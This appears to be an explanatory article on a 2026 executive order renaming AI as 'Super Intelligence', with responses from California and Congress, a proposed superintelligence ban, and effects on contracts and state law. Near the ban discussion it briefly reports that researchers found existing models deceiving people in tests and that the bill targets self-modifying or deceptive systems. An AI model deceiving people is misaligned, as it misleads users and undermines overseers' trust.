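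Such a bill had little time to pass. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Democrats would take back Congress in January. The November 28 deadline left about five weeks before then, and bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced.

### "The enemy" and the promised ban

On October 8, Trump wrote on Truth Social that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" is "THE ENEMY". He called the new name "highly accepted" and "more accurate", according to Raw Story, which noted that the September order sets no penalty for using the old one. The website of Trump's own science office still used the old name that day.

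He went further on October 27, in a post asking when The Wall Street Journal would switch terms. Inside the Suits quotes him as promising that "in short order" the government would be "officially BANNING the term" in "all relevant documents, and everything else", because it was inaccurate. He did not name the document that would impose the ban.

No new directive is publicly known to have followed. On November 6, Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it. Inside the Suits noted that this post didn't name an order, bill or state either. A month later, Giella still said the agencies' instructions came from the September order.

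A ban would probably add little to the order, which already tells agencies to replace the old name in new letters, reports and web pages. Trump could still set a deadline, tell supervisors to discipline staff who miss it, or withdraw the exception for documents that agencies have already issued. He could not use a directive to change statutes or, in most cases, regulations.

The promised ban on the term in "everything else" cannot cover The Wall Street Journal, because the First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of words. The White House can still pressure the press without a ban. In February 2025 it barred AP reporters from some events because the AP kept writing "Gulf of Mexico".

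Some business leaders adopted the name without being ordered to. Michael Dell, the head of Dell Technologies, titled a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" on September 30. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as". Inside the Suits recorded both posts.

### California and Congress keep the old name

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Executive Order N-10-26 on September 30, the day after Trump signed his. State agencies continue to say "artificial intelligence" under Newsom's order, "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

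The two orders do not legally conflict, although Giella writes that Newsom's "directly contradicts" Trump's. Trump's order binds federal agencies, and Newsom's binds California's. A state official may have to use both names, for example when applying for a federal grant with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but neither order prevents the application.

Newsom was also mocking the president. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the order as "declaring the obvious" and quotes Newsom as saying that super intelligence "is clearly not coming from the White House". It also calls the decision permanent, although a successor could revoke the order.

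The old name will probably last longer in the state's laws. On the same day, Newsom signed a package of AI bills, including one that stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Only the legislature, or voters through a ballot measure, can change those laws.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X on December 1 that "starting next year" Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI". Giella reported that he made an exception for any leading large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that has met or nearly met "the high bar of super intelligence".

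Lieu had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His prediction carries some weight because the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote, and they could block one that rewrites the definition. But his "guarantee" is too strong, because he cannot stop Republican members or the president's allies from using "Super Intelligence" in their own bills and speeches.

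Members of both parties still used the old name in December. Hashim and colleagues described a draft SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Celeste Maloy. If Congress passed it under that title, Trump could veto it over the name, but he would also be rejecting its rules on testing and blocking dangerous models. Signing it would give the executive branch another law about "AI" to carry out.

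Under Lieu's exception, someone would have to decide when a model is close enough to superintelligence to be called "SI", and researchers have no agreed test for this. The exception would also give "SI" a different meaning in Congress from the one it has in federal agencies. If a committee asked the Energy Department for a list of its "SI systems", the department would have to list every AI system it has under the order's usage, but very few, perhaps none, under Lieu's.

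### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

The main objection to the new name, which Raw Story made in October, is that it now covers both ordinary software and a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Industry leaders still use the word for the hypothetical machine. In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI used the phrase "As we approach superintelligence", according to Hashim and colleagues. The September order's definition of Super Intelligence also covers products that OpenAI has sold for years.

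The confusion matters most for proposals to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a ban in September and unveiled their bill on September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech. In the same week as Lieu's post, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, and would ban it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before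 releasing it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

The result would be very different if someone read the order's meaning into the ban:

| System | Under the older, technical meaning | Under the executive order's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam filter | Allowed | Banned |
| Program that predicts protein shapes for medical research | Allowed | Banned |
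| General chatbot in use today | Probably allowed, unless another part of the bill covers it | Banned |
| Machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field | Banned | Banned |

If the term takes the order's meaning, the ban would prohibit the technology that Casar hopes will produce medical breakthroughs and the software that the Department of Health and Human Services is testing on public records requests.

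A court would not read the bill this way, because judges use the definition Congress writes into a statute, and an executive order cannot replace it. The confusion is more likely to affect the public argument over the bill. Voters who have seen "Super Intelligence" on government websites could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban chatbots, while those who know the older meaning could read Trump's "100% in favor" post as support for building the machine Sanders fears.

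In remarks on September 22 quoted by Roll Call, Trump moved from "AI" to "SI" to "superintelligence" within a few words while describing the race with China. He apparently used all three to mean the same thing, which makes it harder for listeners to tell the meanings apart.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have found existing models deceiving people in tests, so a broad reading of that clause could cover chatbots and other products already on sale. Congress would have to decide how much deception or help with weapons is enough to ban a system, even if everyone used "superintelligence" in its older sense.

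The order requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" but gives them no new name for superintelligence in the older sense. An official commenting on such a bill who wrote that the department "opposes a ban on SI" would leave readers unsure which systems the department wanted to protect. The official could avoid this by describing the systems, for example as "systems that exceed human ability in nearly every field".

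The administration answers that the technology has outgrown its old name. In September, the White House argued that the most advanced systems no longer just copy or automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence", in a passage that Giella quotes. It also argued that they help people achieve things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, was more cautious, telling Newsweek that the name does not create a technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway".

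These arguments are reasonable for the most capable models, but they don't justify applying the name to every system that meets a definition from 2021, including software that has hardly changed since then. Zidkia's argument also concerns where the technology is heading, so a name based on it is a forecast. Trump seemed to recognize differences of degree on December 4. After saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", he added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Officials who want to be careful with the systems that are "too super" will need a way to distinguish them from the rest, which the official name no longer provides.

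In many documents the context will make the meaning clear. Serious mistakes are more likely in laws, safety rules and international talks, where the term could plausibly have either meaning.

### State laws, contracts and standards

Lawyers raised the more routine concern that federal terms do not match those in state laws, contracts and international standards. Dickey noted that the two names may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

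Suppose a company sells software that flags employees whose work is getting worse. It would need to describe the product as both "SI" and "AI". A federal agency buying it might ask for a list of its "SI" functions. An employer in California needs to know whether the same functions count as "AI" under the new state law on discipline and dismissal. A foreign customer may ask whether the company follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing "artificial intelligence" systems.

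A glossary solves most of this for now, because the order defines SI by reference to existing law. But "SI means AI" is accurate only for the federal definition. California's main statutory definition covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", while the federal one refers to "human-defined objectives". Lawyers could disagree about a system that works out some of its goals from data. The difference predates Trump's order, and a company that treats SI and AI as synonyms everywhere could overlook it.

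A new federal definition would make the glossary less reliable. If Congress limited Super Intelligence to the most capable systems, the company's software could still be AI under California law but no longer be SI under federal law. It might then be unclear whether "SI" in a contract signed in 2026 had its old or new federal meaning. The parties can prevent a dispute by citing 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the contract and stating whether later amendments apply.
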